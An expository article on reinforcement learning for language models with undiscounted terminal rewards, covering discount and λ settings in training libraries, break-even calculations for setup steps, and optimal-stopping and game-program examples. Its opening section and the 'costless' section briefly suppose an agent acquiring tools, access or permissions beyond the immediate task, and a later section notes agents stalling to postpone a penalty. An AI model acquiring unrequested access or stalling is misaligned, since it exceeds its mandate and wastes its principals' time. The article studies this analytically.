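# Undiscounted terminal-reward objectives in language-model reinforcement learning

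## Rewards, episodes and discounting in language-model training

In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that highly rewarded behaviour becomes more common. Developers of large language models use it after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, the reward usually comes once, at the end of an attempt, and the objective does not reduce it for the time the attempt took.

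Textbook reinforcement learning often discounts rewards, so a reward is worth less the later it arrives. Without discounting, delay alone does not reduce the reward, so training might favour a model that spends a long time preparing, for instance by gathering tools or access, before it does what it was asked to do.

### Two training attempts

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a fairly clear example of training on mathematics. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained it on problems with known answers. The model writes out its working token by token and puts its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a simple program can compare it with the correct one. This accuracy check ignores the working. A second check, also on the finished text, rewards the model for enclosing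 its reasoning in the required tags. An attempt could run to 32,768 tokens in the first part of training and 65,536 afterwards, so the model can generate tens of thousands of tokens before it completes the output and receives the reward.

Here a step, or unit of action, is one token. At each step, the model picks the next token based on the problem and everything it has written so far. Yang and colleagues point out that the next state is just the existing text with that token added, so all the randomness comes from the model's own choices.

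Tool-using agents do get answers back. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 72-billion-parameter model to fix faults in real software projects. The agent first reads a report of the fault. It then issues a command, perhaps to list the files in a folder, and the computer returns the output. It opens a file, edits some lines, runs a test, reads the error message, and carries on in this way until it issues a "submit" command, which ends the attempt. The basic reward is 1 if the final version of the code passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails. (Golubev and colleagues also subtract a penalty from attempts that run past a set number of turns, a complication to put aside for the moment.)

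Each such exchange is called a turn and consists of one output from the model, such as a tool call, followed by the environment's reply. A turn can contain hundreds of tokens, and an attempt can contain dozens of turns. In *SWE-Master* (2026), another project on software agents, most of the solved attempts took between 20 and 60 turns. Training set-ups impose a limit, so an agent that never submits is eventually stopped. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), for example, the attempt ends when the agent signals that it has finished or reaches the turn limit, and tests on the state of the environment then determine the reward.

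In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) assign the reward to the last token of the last turn. Every earlier token has a reward of zero.

### From reward to return

In both attempts, the *policy* is the model viewed as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. A *trajectory* is the full record of one attempt, from prompt to final output. The *episode* is the period in which the attempt runs and reward counts, and it ends with the answer or the "submit" command. A *terminal reward* is a single reward given at the end of the episode, with zero reward before it.

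Training tries to raise the expected *return*, the total reward that follows a given step. Number the steps of an episode and let r_t stand for the reward at step t, with T the last step. The return from step t is then

G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + … + γ^(T−t)·r_T

where γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Course slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) give the standard reason for having it. When a task has a final step, the plain sum of rewards works perfectly well as a return. A task that goes on without limit has no final step, the plain sum can grow without bound, and discounting keeps it finite.

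With a terminal reward nearly all of the formula disappears. Every term except the last is zero, so if the final reward is R,

G_t = γ^(T−t)·R

which is the reward multiplied by γ once for each of the T−t steps that separate it from step t. (Yang and colleagues number rewards one step later and so have T−t−1 in the exponent. At γ = 1 the two versions agree exactly, and otherwise they differ by a single factor of γ.)

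Small differences in γ matter a great deal over long delays. A reward of 1 that arrives 1,000 steps from now adds about 0.00004 to the current return at γ = 0.99, about 0.905 at γ = 0.9999, and 1 at γ = 1, where delay has no effect. Even γ = 0.9999 discounts heavily over the lengths that reasoning models reach. At the start of a 32,768-token attempt, a reward of 1 at the end would add roughly 0.04 to the return.

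Training is *undiscounted* when γ = 1, which makes the return from every step of the episode equal to R. A correct answer earns the same reward after 1,000 tokens as after 10,000, and a wrong answer earns nothing at any length. Yang and colleagues note that any γ below 1 would make the terminal reward smaller for longer responses and so create an implicit preference for short ones.

The effect of a γ below 1 depends on whether it applies per turn or per token. For an agent that needs 40 more turns of 500 tokens each, applying γ = 0.9999 once per turn leaves the final reward with 99.6 per cent of its value. Applying it once per token discounts the reward over 20,000 steps and leaves about 13.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues prove that at γ = 1, given the same rewards and stopping rules, an episode has the same task return whether it is described in turns or in tokens.

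### Kinds of training, and how the update works

Writers distinguish training regimes mainly by where the reward comes from and how much happens before it arrives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes responses, and a reward model fitted to people's preferences between responses scores them (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether the outcome, such as a boxed answer, is correct. In agentic training, the model acts on an environment over many turns before the reward arrives, and that reward often also comes from a program's check, such as software tests.

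*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats preference-based training as a single-step decision with γ = 1, where the step is the whole response. Its formula for agentic training uses a γ strictly below 1. In practice, however, Yang and colleagues report that nearly all training frameworks for language models set γ to 1, which is mathematically safe because the episodes have finite length.

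All three regimes usually train the model with policy-gradient updates. Each update samples several attempts from the current policy and compares each attempt's return with an average. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in better-than-average attempts more probable and those in worse-than-average attempts less probable.

For the two systems above, the average is taken over a group of attempts at the same problem, 16 per question for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and 10 per task for the software agent. Both teams subtract the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, then divide by the group's standard deviation to get the attempt's *advantage*. If 4 of 10 attempts succeed and there is no length penalty, the mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.49, so each success has an advantage of about +1.22 and each failure about −0.82. Every token the model wrote in an attempt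 is assigned that attempt's advantage.

### Two meanings of "costless"

*Setup steps* earn no reward themselves but may make later success more likely. For example, an agent might write a test that reproduces a fault before changing the faulty code, build itself a search tool, or obtain permissions it expects to need. The absence of a discount could matter for these steps. Suppose an agent can attempt a task directly in 20 turns, or first spend 12 extra turns on setup for a somewhat better chance of success. If the delay doesn't reduce the reward, does anything else discourage the slower route?

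The answer depends on which of two meanings of "cost" is intended. The *objective cost* of extra steps is the fall in expected return that they cause when the chance of success stays the same. It follows directly from the formula for the training objective. At γ = 0.9999 per token, 1,000 extra tokens reduce the expected return by nearly a tenth. At γ = 1, with a terminal reward and no other penalties, they do not reduce it.

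The *learning cost* is the extra difficulty of discovering or reinforcing a longer behaviour, and it can be large even when the objective cost is zero. Policy-gradient training can only strengthen what the policy already does at least occasionally. Yang and colleagues observe that the probability of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the chain of reasoning, because an early mistake can spoil the steps that depend on it. For example, if a useful setup requires the right action at each of 10 turns, and the untrained policy picks the right one half the time, it completes the setup in one of every 1,024 attempts on average. A group of 10 attempts then has about a 1 per cent chance of containing a complete setup, so most training groups would contain no example of it even if it doubled the agent's success rate.

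On hard tasks, every attempt in a group may fail. Each reward then equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the update. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a critical challenge for methods that rely on the final outcome. Golubev and colleagues drop attempts with zero advantage from the update. If a task can be solved only through a long behaviour, training therefore does not reinforce that behaviour until an attempt happens to complete it.

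Once training finds a good long behaviour, the update must also strengthen the right parts of it. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way of assigning credit to separate turns, explains that a terminal reward can rank a successful trajectory above failed ones but cannot distinguish useful tool calls from redundant or harmful ones within the same trajectory. Golubev and colleagues similarly note that, in their own training, a single advantage spread over thousands of tokens can make updates noisy and inefficient. In a successful attempt, the update reinforces a pointless detour as much as the decisive edit. This noise isn't consistently biased against setup steps, however. Over enough attempts the error should average out, since a detour that has no effect is about as likely to appear in a failure as in a success, but a training run has a limited number of attempts.

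In *SWE-Master*, attempts with more turns succeeded less often, but this doesn't establish that training pushes the policy away from long attempts. Harder tasks probably take more turns, and that alone would produce the pattern. An update that compares attempts at the same task doesn't measure differences in difficulty between tasks. It would discourage length if longer attempts at a given task succeeded less often, and the figures from *SWE-Master* don't isolate that effect.

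A policy can also overcome the difficulty of learning longer behaviour, at least where the extra length helps soon enough for the policy to discover the benefit. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not rewarded for length, but Guo and colleagues report that its responses grew steadily longer over training as it began checking its work and trying alternative approaches. Its accuracy on the AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during the same training. The software agent of Golubev and colleagues also came to use markedly more turns per attempt in a second stage of training that doubled the turn limit, despite a penalty on overlong attempts. In both cases success increased along with length, so neither is evidence that undiscounted training favours slowness for its own sake.

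## Finding which discount a training run uses, and why it is usually one

The objective penalizes extra steps unless the discount γ is 1, so anyone judging a training run needs to know its discount first. The value may be in the paper describing the run, the developers' settings, or the defaults of their software library.

### Looking up the value

A formula in a paper may not show which discount the experiments used, because writers often start from the textbook definition of return, which includes γ whether or not they intend to discount. In *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025) define γ as strictly between 0 and 1 in their theory, but remark shortly afterwards that, when training language models from human feedback, "we will only ever take γ=1". Likewise, the formula with γ below 1 in the survey by Zhang and colleagues doesn't show what value any particular agent's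 developers used.

A run's own settings are better evidence, though they often omit the discount. OpenRLHF's *RL Training Guide*, the manual for an open-source training library, gives a complete command for training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics. The command sets dozens of options, including a limit of 64,000 new tokens per response, but not the discount. The run therefore uses the library's default of 1.0, which the manual describes as treating the whole trajectory as one episode with no discounting.

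Setting names also change between versions. According to OpenRLHF's *Common CLI Options*, a script from an earlier release would set the discount with `--gamma`, but version 0.10.2 accepts only `--algo.advantage.gamma`. Other settings have names that suggest a time preference but don't control one. The *Config Explanation* page for verl, another open-source library, shows a default file containing `horizon: 10000`. This setting is part of the mechanism that adjusts the penalty for drifting from a saved earlier model, and it doesn't limit how far ahead reward counts. In OpenRLHF, `--train.num_episodes` sets how many times training goes through the prompts, not the length of an attempt.

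Even a γ in the right place has no effect if the training algorithm doesn't use it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older of the two most common algorithms, trains a second network called a *critic* to predict the return from each step, and γ enters that calculation. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the group-comparison method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, needs no critic and, in its basic form, has no γ. Trinity-RFT's *Align configuration with veRL*, a guide to converting verl's settings for use in a different library, pairs γ with PPO and a related algorithm, REINFORCE++, but not with GRPO. A GRPO run whose configuration file has γ = 0.99 is therefore probably undiscounted.

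If γ is below 1 and the algorithm uses it, the strength of the discount depends on what counts as a step. OpenRLHF converts every attempt into a sequence of tokens before calculating the update, even when the agent acts in turns, so its γ should apply per token. A value copied from a run that discounts once per turn would discount rewards far more heavily in OpenRLHF.

### How λ differs from γ

Most PPO configurations list λ (lambda) next to γ, and because it is also between 0 and 1, it is easy to mistake for a discount. λ controls how much the update relies on the critic's predictions instead of the actual outcome.

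Write V(s_t) for the critic's prediction of the return from step t. After each step, the calculation measures how much the outlook has changed:

δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

It then adds up the later changes, with a smaller weight on the more distant ones, to estimate the advantage of the action at step t:

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)·δ_(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ_(t+2) + …

This is *generalised advantage estimation*, or GAE. With γ = 1 and a terminal reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, V is the critic's estimate of the chance of success. If that estimate rises from 0.60 to 0.66 during some setup work, the changes over the setup add up to +0.06.

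With λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel and the advantage is R − V(s_t), the final outcome minus the original prediction. If the original prediction was 0.60 and the attempt succeeds, the advantage is 0.40. With λ = 0, only the first term remains, so the advantage depends entirely on the change over the next step. Brown and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between the full outcome, which is unbiased but very noisy, and the one-step version, which is much less noisy but biased by the critic's errors.

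With γ = 1 and an accurate critic, setting λ = 0.95 creates no preference for speed, even though the formula multiplies γ by λ and the weight falls to 0.6 per cent after 100 tokens. A γ below 1 lowers the critic's target for every state from which success is still far away, but λ doesn't change that target. If the critic is accurate, later changes in its predictions average out to zero, so giving them less weight leaves the expected advantage the same. With an inaccurate critic, λ can affect how well a policy learns long behaviours.

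Ren and colleagues maximize the expected final reward, with γ = 1, and use λ to assign credit. They set λ to 0.80 between turns and 0.95 between tokens within a turn. They estimate roughly how far each setting carries credit as 1/(1 − λ), which gives five turns and twenty tokens. Because γ = 1, an agent still gets the same reward for succeeding on turn 40 as on turn 5.

### A discount in the objective or only in the estimate

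A developer may set γ below 1 to make the model maximise discounted reward, or may care only about undiscounted reward and use γ to reduce noise, since distant outcomes depend on many things besides the current action. In *The role of the discount factor gamma in policy gradient algorithms*, a question on the Ray software project's forum, a user interprets Ray's reinforcement learning library in the second way, as still maximising the undiscounted sum even if γ is below 1 in the advantage calculation.

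A forum question is weak evidence about the library, and with a terminal reward the reading is too reassuring. Number the steps from 1 to T and leave the baseline aside. The exact gradient of the discounted objective gives the action at step t a weight of

γ^(t−1) · γ^(T−t) · R = γ^(T−1) · R

which is the same for every token in the attempt. Standard implementations leave out the first factor and use γ^(T−t)·R. Tokens near the end then receive almost full credit and tokens near the beginning receive little. In general this update is the exact gradient of neither the discounted nor the undiscounted objective.

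Even a per-token discount as close to one as γ = 0.9999 favours speed. An agent might have a 0.60 chance of success if it attempts a task directly in 20 turns, and a 0.66 chance if it first spends 12 extra turns on setup. At 500 tokens a turn, the routes take 10,000 and 16,000 tokens, so a success is worth 0.37 at the start of the direct route and 0.20 at the start of the longer one. The expected discounted reward is therefore 0.60 × 0.37 = 0.22 for the direct route and 0.66 × 0.20 = 0.13 for the longer one. At the first token, where the agent commits to a route, the update strengthens the direct route even though it succeeds less often.

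The missing factor equals 1 at the first token, so the comparison between actions there is the same under the exact discounted gradient. Later in the attempt, the two versions weight each decision differently, but both favor whichever action has the higher discounted return from that point. When judging how training treats slow steps, a γ below 1 in the advantage calculation therefore counts as a time penalty, whatever the developer intended.

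### What published runs and libraries use

Yang and colleagues state that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. They cite only two works, but the documentation of the main open libraries is consistent with this. *PPO Trainer*, a reference page for Hugging Face's TRL library, gives defaults of γ = 1.0 and λ = 0.95, and NVIDIA's PPO configuration for NeMo RL uses the same values. verl and OpenRLHF set both to 1.0, as does Trinity-RFT's *trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.ppo_advantage module*.

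| Library or training run | Kind of evidence | γ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| verl | library default | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OpenRLHF | library default | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hugging Face (TRL) | library default for PPO | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| NVIDIA (NeMo RL) | PPO configuration | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| Trinity-RFT | library default for PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Brown and colleagues, summarisation and dialogue | statement in the paper | 1 | TRL default unless specified |
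| Ren and colleagues, search and tool-using agents | objective in the paper | 1 | 0.80 per turn, 0.95 per token |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, mathematics | inferred from the update rule | 1 in effect | none |

The entry for DeepSeek-R1-Zero is inferred from the fact that every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, however far it is from the end, which leaves no place for a discount. The evidence for earlier systems is less direct. Yang and colleagues trace large-scale reinforcement learning on language models to InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human preferences with PPO in 2022. They cite InstructGPT and DeepSeek-R1 as evidence that the standard formulation, including γ = 1, works in practice.

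The five defaults match partly because some were copied. Trinity-RFT credits verl as the reference for its PPO calculation, and Brown and colleagues ran their experiments on a modified copy of TRL and inherited its defaults. A developer who uses any of these libraries and doesn't set the discount will train without discounting.

All of this evidence comes from open software and published research, so it can't show which discount OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind use in the private code that trains their current models. For those models, γ = 1 is a reasonable guess, and anyone whose argument depends on it should say that it is a guess.

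### Reasons for leaving out the discount

The usual justification for γ = 1, that finite episodes keep the return bounded, only shows that γ = 1 is allowed, because the return over a finite episode is bounded for any γ between 0 and 1. With a terminal reward, the return is bounded even without a length limit, since the sum has only one nonzero term.

The length limit also matters because, without one, an undiscounted agent that always picks an action with the highest value could put off collecting a reward forever. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) studies undiscounted problems with no fixed end, where most existing convergence proofs don't apply because they assume γ below 1. In one of its examples, an agent can either move on and collect a reward of 1 or stay where it is without penalty. Staying for one more step is exactly as good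 as moving on, because the reward will still be there afterwards. This remains true at every later step, so such an agent could keep staying.

Any discount would break the tie in favour of moving on. So would a turn limit, because the agent would eventually run out of turns in which to collect the reward. Lee and Ryu also show that policy-gradient methods avoid this problem. Their analysis considers only policies that give every action some positive probability, as a language model's output layer does, and such a policy eventually leaves the waiting state. Their convergence proofs are for tabular policies, which store a separate probability for each action in each state, so they don't guarantee that training a large neural network will converge. The example is still useful for thinking about patience because it shows that an agent can wait forever without preferring to wait, if nothing in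 its objective makes it stop.

A better reason to choose γ = 1 is that the return then matches what developers usually want to improve. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the expected return is the probability of success, or accuracy. With a discount, the expected return can rise while accuracy falls. In the example with γ = 0.9999, switching from the setup route to the direct one would raise a policy's discounted return from 0.13 to 0.22 but lower its accuracy from 0.66 to 0.60.

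The undiscounted return equals accuracy exactly only when the reward depends on the outcome alone. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also earned reward for correct formatting, and the software agent of Golubev and colleagues lost some reward for running long. In training on human preferences, the return is a preference score, not a success rate. Accuracy also leaves out the user's waiting time and the computing bill, so it is the right target only for someone who doesn't mind either.

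Preference training has a more technical reason for setting γ = 1. A developer can treat either the whole response or each token as an action, and in both cases training normally includes a penalty for departing from a reference model. Brown and colleagues show that at γ = 1 the token-by-token penalties add up, on average, to the penalty for the whole response, so the two descriptions are equivalent. With γ below 1, later departures would be penalized less than earlier ones.

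Long outputs seem to provide the most practical argument for setting γ to 1, but they only count against values that are too low for the response length. At γ = 0.9999 per token, almost nothing remains of a reward at the end of a 64,000-token response, so a critic would have to make useful distinctions between tiny numbers. At γ = 0.999999, the same reward keeps 94 per cent of its value. Long outputs also don't explain the TRL default, since that library's PPO configuration has a default response length of 53 tokens. Over that distance, γ = 0.99 would leave 59 per cent of the reward, and γ = 0.9999 would leave more than 99 per cent.

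Small rewards are less of a problem for methods that divide by the group's standard deviation. If every reward in a group shrinks by the same factor, the mean and standard deviation shrink by that factor too, so the advantages don't change. The discount matters when it shrinks the rewards for long successes more than those for short ones.

Finally, text has no natural unit of time. A token takes a fraction of a second to produce, while a tool call of 30 tokens may start a job that runs for an hour. A per-token discount would reduce the reward by almost nothing for that hour but by a great deal for a few pages of reasoning. It would also reduce the reward more for the same sentence in a language that the tokenizer splits into more tokens. This is a strong objection to measuring delay in tokens. It has less force for agents, whose developers can count turns or measure elapsed time, and it gives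 no reason to think that delay doesn't matter.

### The case for a small discount

Yang and colleagues argue that γ below 1 deserves more attention as a simple way to control length. Developers mostly try to shorten responses by changing the reward or cutting attempts off, while leaving γ at 1. PPO libraries already have a setting for γ, so adding a discount would mean changing one number, with no target length or threshold to choose. Only a few systems use a discount, including the research agents Kimi-Researcher and IterResearch. Yang and colleagues suggest studying how a discount interacts with existing length controls, and whether combining them works better than using either alone.

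One advantage of a discount over a per-token penalty is that it doesn't make giving up better than trying. Suppose an agent solves a task 5 per cent of the time if it makes a long attempt and never if it gives up at once. If the penalty for the long attempt is 0.10, its expected return is 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05, so giving up is better. If a discount halves the final reward instead, the expected return is 0.025, so the attempt is still worth making. Under the discount, a failed attempt gets zero reward whatever its length, so the agent gains nothing by failing sooner.

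This depends on failure earning zero. If a failed attempt earned −1, discounting would make the penalty smaller for a late failure than for an early one, so an agent that expected to fail would do better by stalling. The discount also applies equally to productive and wasted tokens. In the earlier example, 6,000 tokens of useful setup reduce the value of a success by the same proportion as 6,000 tokens of repetition, so the setup has to raise the success rate enough to make up for the reduction. One value of γ is also hard to fit to tasks of very different lengths, since a discount that slightly favours brevity in a 1,000-token answer can remove most of the reward from an agent's 16,000-token attempt.

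## Working out what a slow step costs when only the outcome counts

A short calculation shows how much a slower route must raise the success rate to offset the discount, and how that requirement changes when γ = 1.

### The break-even improvement

Suppose an agent can finish a task in n steps with success probability p, or spend k extra steps first and succeed with probability p′. Success earns 1, failure earns 0, and each step multiplies the reward by γ. At the start of the attempt, the expected discounted returns are

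- direct route: p·γ^n
- slower route: p′·γ^(n+k)

The slower route is better when the second quantity is larger than the first. Dividing both by p·γ^(n+k) leaves the condition

p′/p > γ^(−k)

The length of the direct route, n, has dropped out, so only the extra steps and the ratio of the two success rates matter. (The formula for the return given earlier applies one factor of γ fewer to each route. That changes both values in the same proportion and leaves the comparison alone.)

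Because the condition depends on the ratio of success rates, discounting allows far more delay on hard tasks than on easy ones. At γ = 0.99 per turn, an agent can take as many as 68 extra turns to raise its success rate from 0.02 to 0.04 and still increase its expected discounted return. For a rise from 0.90 to 0.92, the same gain in percentage points, the limit is only 2 extra turns. If an agent already succeeds 90 per cent of the time, any setup longer than 10 turns lowers its expected discounted return, even if it makes success certain.

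*Issues Concerning the Realizability of Blackwell Optimal Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Denis, 2019) describes a problem with the same condition. An agent can stay where it is and collect a small reward ε at every step, or walk H steps to a place where the reward is much larger. If the larger reward is 1 per step, staying has the higher discounted value exactly when ε > γ^H. Replacing ε with p/p′ and H with k gives the condition for preferring the direct route. Denis's main concern is that a suitable γ becomes harder to choose as tasks get longer. With ε = 0.01, walking 100 steps is better than staying at any γ above about 0.955, but walking 1,000 steps is better only when γ is above about 0.995.

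The discount can also be read as a risk of interruption. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, explain that multiplying rewards by γ at each step gives the same expected return as leaving them undiscounted and ending the episode with probability 1 − γ at each step, whatever the agent does. At γ = 0.99 per turn, 12 extra turns are therefore equivalent to an 11 per cent chance of losing the reward before the work is finished, while at γ = 1 they add no such risk.

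### Twelve turns of setup

In the earlier example, 12 turns of setup before a 20-turn task raise the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.66. The ratio of the success rates is 1.10, so setup pays when γ^(−12) is below 1.10. The break-even discount per turn is

γ = 1.10^(−1/12) ≈ 0.992

The agent writes 500 tokens a turn, so the extra 12 turns add 6,000 tokens. The break-even discount per token is therefore 1.10^(−1/6000), or about 0.999984.

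| γ per turn | Equivalent γ per token | Direct route | Setup first | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.660 | setup |
| 0.995 | 0.99999 | 0.543 | 0.562 | setup |
| 0.992 | 0.999984 | 0.512 | 0.512 | neither |
| 0.99 | 0.99998 | 0.491 | 0.479 | direct |
| 0.951 | 0.9999 | 0.221 | 0.133 | direct |

Without a discount, setup increases the expected return by 0.06. With a discount factor of 0.995 per turn, setup must raise the success rate to at least 0.637 to be worthwhile, and the actual rate of 0.66 is slightly above that. At 0.99 the threshold rises to 0.677, so setup is no longer worthwhile. The same improvement would justify up to 19 turns of setup at γ = 0.995, but only 9 at γ = 0.99.

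At γ = 0.9999 per token, the 6,000 extra tokens would have to multiply the success rate by 1.82 to offset the discounting. A success rate of 0.60 would have to rise above 1, so no setup of this length could increase the discounted return.

These figures use the average length for every attempt by a given route. When γ is below 1, variation in length slightly raises the expected discounted return, because finishing a few turns early raises the return more than finishing the same number of turns late lowers it. For example, if the setup took 2 turns half the time and 22 turns the other half, its return at γ = 0.99 would be 0.481 instead of 0.479. Only the lengths of successful attempts matter, since failed attempts receive no reward. At γ = 1, length doesn't affect the return.

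### What a zero cost implies

When γ = 1, γ^(−k) equals 1 for every k, and the condition becomes p′ > p. Any improvement in the success rate then justifies any number of extra steps. A setup of 10,000 turns that raised the success rate from 0.600 to 0.601 would have a higher expected return than the direct route, unless something else in the training run, such as a turn limit, penalized the extra turns.

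If the extra steps don't improve the success rate, the two routes have equal returns. Denis notes more generally that, at γ = 1, the order in which rewards arrive doesn't affect a policy's value. Dewanto and Gallagher call total reward "underselective" for this reason. In one of their examples, two policies both have a total reward of 2, but one is better under a discounted criterion.

Removing the discount removes a penalty for delay but doesn't reward delay. An agent that spends 1,000 turns on nothing and then succeeds gets the same reward as one that succeeds at once, and if the idle turns make success less likely, its expected return is lower. Preparation increases expected return only if it raises the chance of success. Whether it does depends on the training tasks and can't be inferred from γ = 1.

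The training update shows the same thing. Suppose a policy chooses setup with probability q, and training adjusts the log-odds of that choice. The expected return is (1 − q)·p + q·p′, and its slope with respect to the log-odds is

q(1 − q)(p′ − p)

In the example, with q = 0.5, the slope is 0.015 towards setup. With a discount of γ = 0.99 per turn, the discounted returns replace p and p′, and the slope is about 0.003 towards the direct route. If γ = 1 and both routes succeed equally often, the slope is zero. The update then leaves the choice unchanged on average, so a habit of hurrying or dawdling from earlier training can persist.

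A small slope can also take a long time to affect training. An agent would have to try each route about 130 times before the 0.06 difference in success rates was as large as its standard error. For the 10,000-turn setup that adds 0.001, it would need about 480,000 attempts with and without the setup. The objective ranks even tiny improvements correctly, but a real training run may never include enough attempts to detect them.

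A developer who cares about success first and speed second could use γ only to break ties. Dewanto and Gallagher discuss this as *Blackwell optimality*. A Blackwell-optimal policy remains best for every γ from some threshold up to, but not including, 1. In the example, any γ between about 0.9921 and 1 keeps setup the better choice and gives the shorter of two equally successful routes a higher return. In practice the threshold is hard to find, and rounding errors can hide the preference for speed when γ is very close to 1.

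### Agents that never finish

With no discount and no limit on the length of an attempt, there may be no best time to stop. *Optimal stopping* is the branch of probability that studies such choices. *Optimal Stopping and Applications* describes its subject as choosing when to take a given action, based on what one has observed so far, to maximise an expected payoff or minimise an expected cost.

Suppose an agent that stops at step n receives a reward of 1 − 1/n. It might be checking its work, with each check removing some of the remaining chance of error. Stopping at step 10 earns 0.9, and stopping at step 100 earns 0.99. Waiting one more step always earns more, but an agent that always waits never stops and receives 0, the lowest possible return.

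A discount restores a best stopping time, at about 1/√(1 − γ) steps, which is around step 10 for γ = 0.99 and step 100 for γ = 0.9999. A step limit also restores one, but it is the last step allowed.

In this example, waiting is strictly better at each step. In the Lee and Ryu example described earlier, an agent can collect a reward of 1 or stay, and staying is just as good as collecting. Both actions have the same *optimal action value*, the return an agent can expect if it takes a given action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. An agent that chooses actions by their learned values, as in Q-learning, can therefore stay forever and earn nothing, even though every value is correct.

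Policy-gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. Lee and Ryu prove that one of them, *natural policy gradient*, converges to the best possible expected return if no reward is negative. This method rescales each update according to how much it would change the policy. After k updates, the gap between the policy's expected return and the best possible return is at most a constant divided by k + 1. The constant depends partly on how many steps the best policy takes, so guaranteeing the same gap can take more updates on long tasks.

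Lee and Ryu's convergence proof covers only tabular policies. They also leave open whether the ordinary, unscaled policy gradient converges with softmax probabilities, so their theorem doesn't establish that the updates commonly used for language models converge.

The guarantee also covers only return, so a policy can satisfy it and still be slow. If a policy leaves the waiting state with probability 0.001 at each step, it takes 1,000 steps on average to collect the reward, but its undiscounted return is already 1 and can't be improved. The same applies to the small grid worlds in which Lee and Ryu test their methods, where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise. The natural policy gradient reaches the best possible return there, but a policy that wanders and always reaches the goal is also optimal.

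The guarantee doesn't hold when rewards can be negative. In another part of the same example, an agent earns 0 as long as it stays put and −1 if it leaves, so the best policy is to stay forever. A softmax policy gives every action some positive probability, so it eventually leaves, and its expected return is −1. When Lee and Ryu ran their algorithms on the example, the gap from the optimum never closed. The theorem's condition allows rewards of 1 for success and 0 for failure, but not 1 and −1. Without a length limit, rewards of 1 and −1 can also give an agent a reason to stall. If it expected to succeed 30 per cent of the time, its expected return would be 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 for finishing and 0 for never finishing.

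Discounting doesn't always prevent endless delay either. Yin, Wen and colleagues give a two-state example in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). An agent receives a reward of −1 for moving from the first state to the second, where it can either leave for good with a reward of −1 or go back with a reward of γ, the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, circling forever has a discounted return of −1 and leaving has a discounted return of −1.9, so the discounted objective favours circling. Without discounting, each lap loses 0.1, so the total return from circling falls without limit.

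Yin and colleagues conclude that raising γ does not always fix this problem, but in their example the reward for going back rises with γ. If that reward stayed at 0.9, raising γ to 0.99 would make leaving the better choice. The example also works only with negative rewards, because the agent gains by postponing a penalty.

### Game programs that don't hurry

Developers have trained many board-game programs on the result alone, so these programs give some evidence of what happens when fast and slow successes earn the same reward. AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, learns by playing against itself and picks moves using a neural network and a tree search over possible continuations.

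*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) studied agents of this type playing Hex, a game in which each player tries to build a chain across the board. The winner receives 1 and the loser −1, with no discount and no bonus for a quick win. In one position, Black could no longer lose, and most available moves had an estimated value above 0.98. The program played on from there 100 times and took more moves than it needed in 49 of the games. A program that favored delay for its own sake would presumably have wasted moves in nearly all of them.

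In a second position, Black could win immediately, but across 100 searches the program usually gave a higher probability to a move that won one turn later. Both moves earn the same reward, so something else breaks the tie, perhaps the network's initial move probabilities or small errors in its estimates. The developers of MoHex, another strong Hex program, avoided the problem by hard-coding their program to complete a winning connection.

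When several moves have the same expected result, an agent can also choose the one that ends the game early. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a chess position in which AlphaZero, playing Black, forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster commented that other moves also drew against perfect play and would have given White a chance to go wrong. AlphaZero's training gave it no reason to prefer those moves, because all the drawing moves had the same expected result. By contrast, in a game where stalemate counted as a win, AlphaZero passed over a tempting check for a slower approach. The commentary in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) explains that AlphaZero was optimised only for the final result.

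The best-known case is weaker evidence about time. In the second game that AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, commentators called AlphaGo's move 167, of 211, "slack". *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* tentatively suggests that AlphaGo wasted the move because it already expected to win. But a slack move in Go usually gives up points, and *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) traces the poor endgame moves of AlphaGo's descendants to a reward that ignores the winning margin. Such moves show that the program didn't play for a larger margin, which isn't quite the same as not playing for a faster win.

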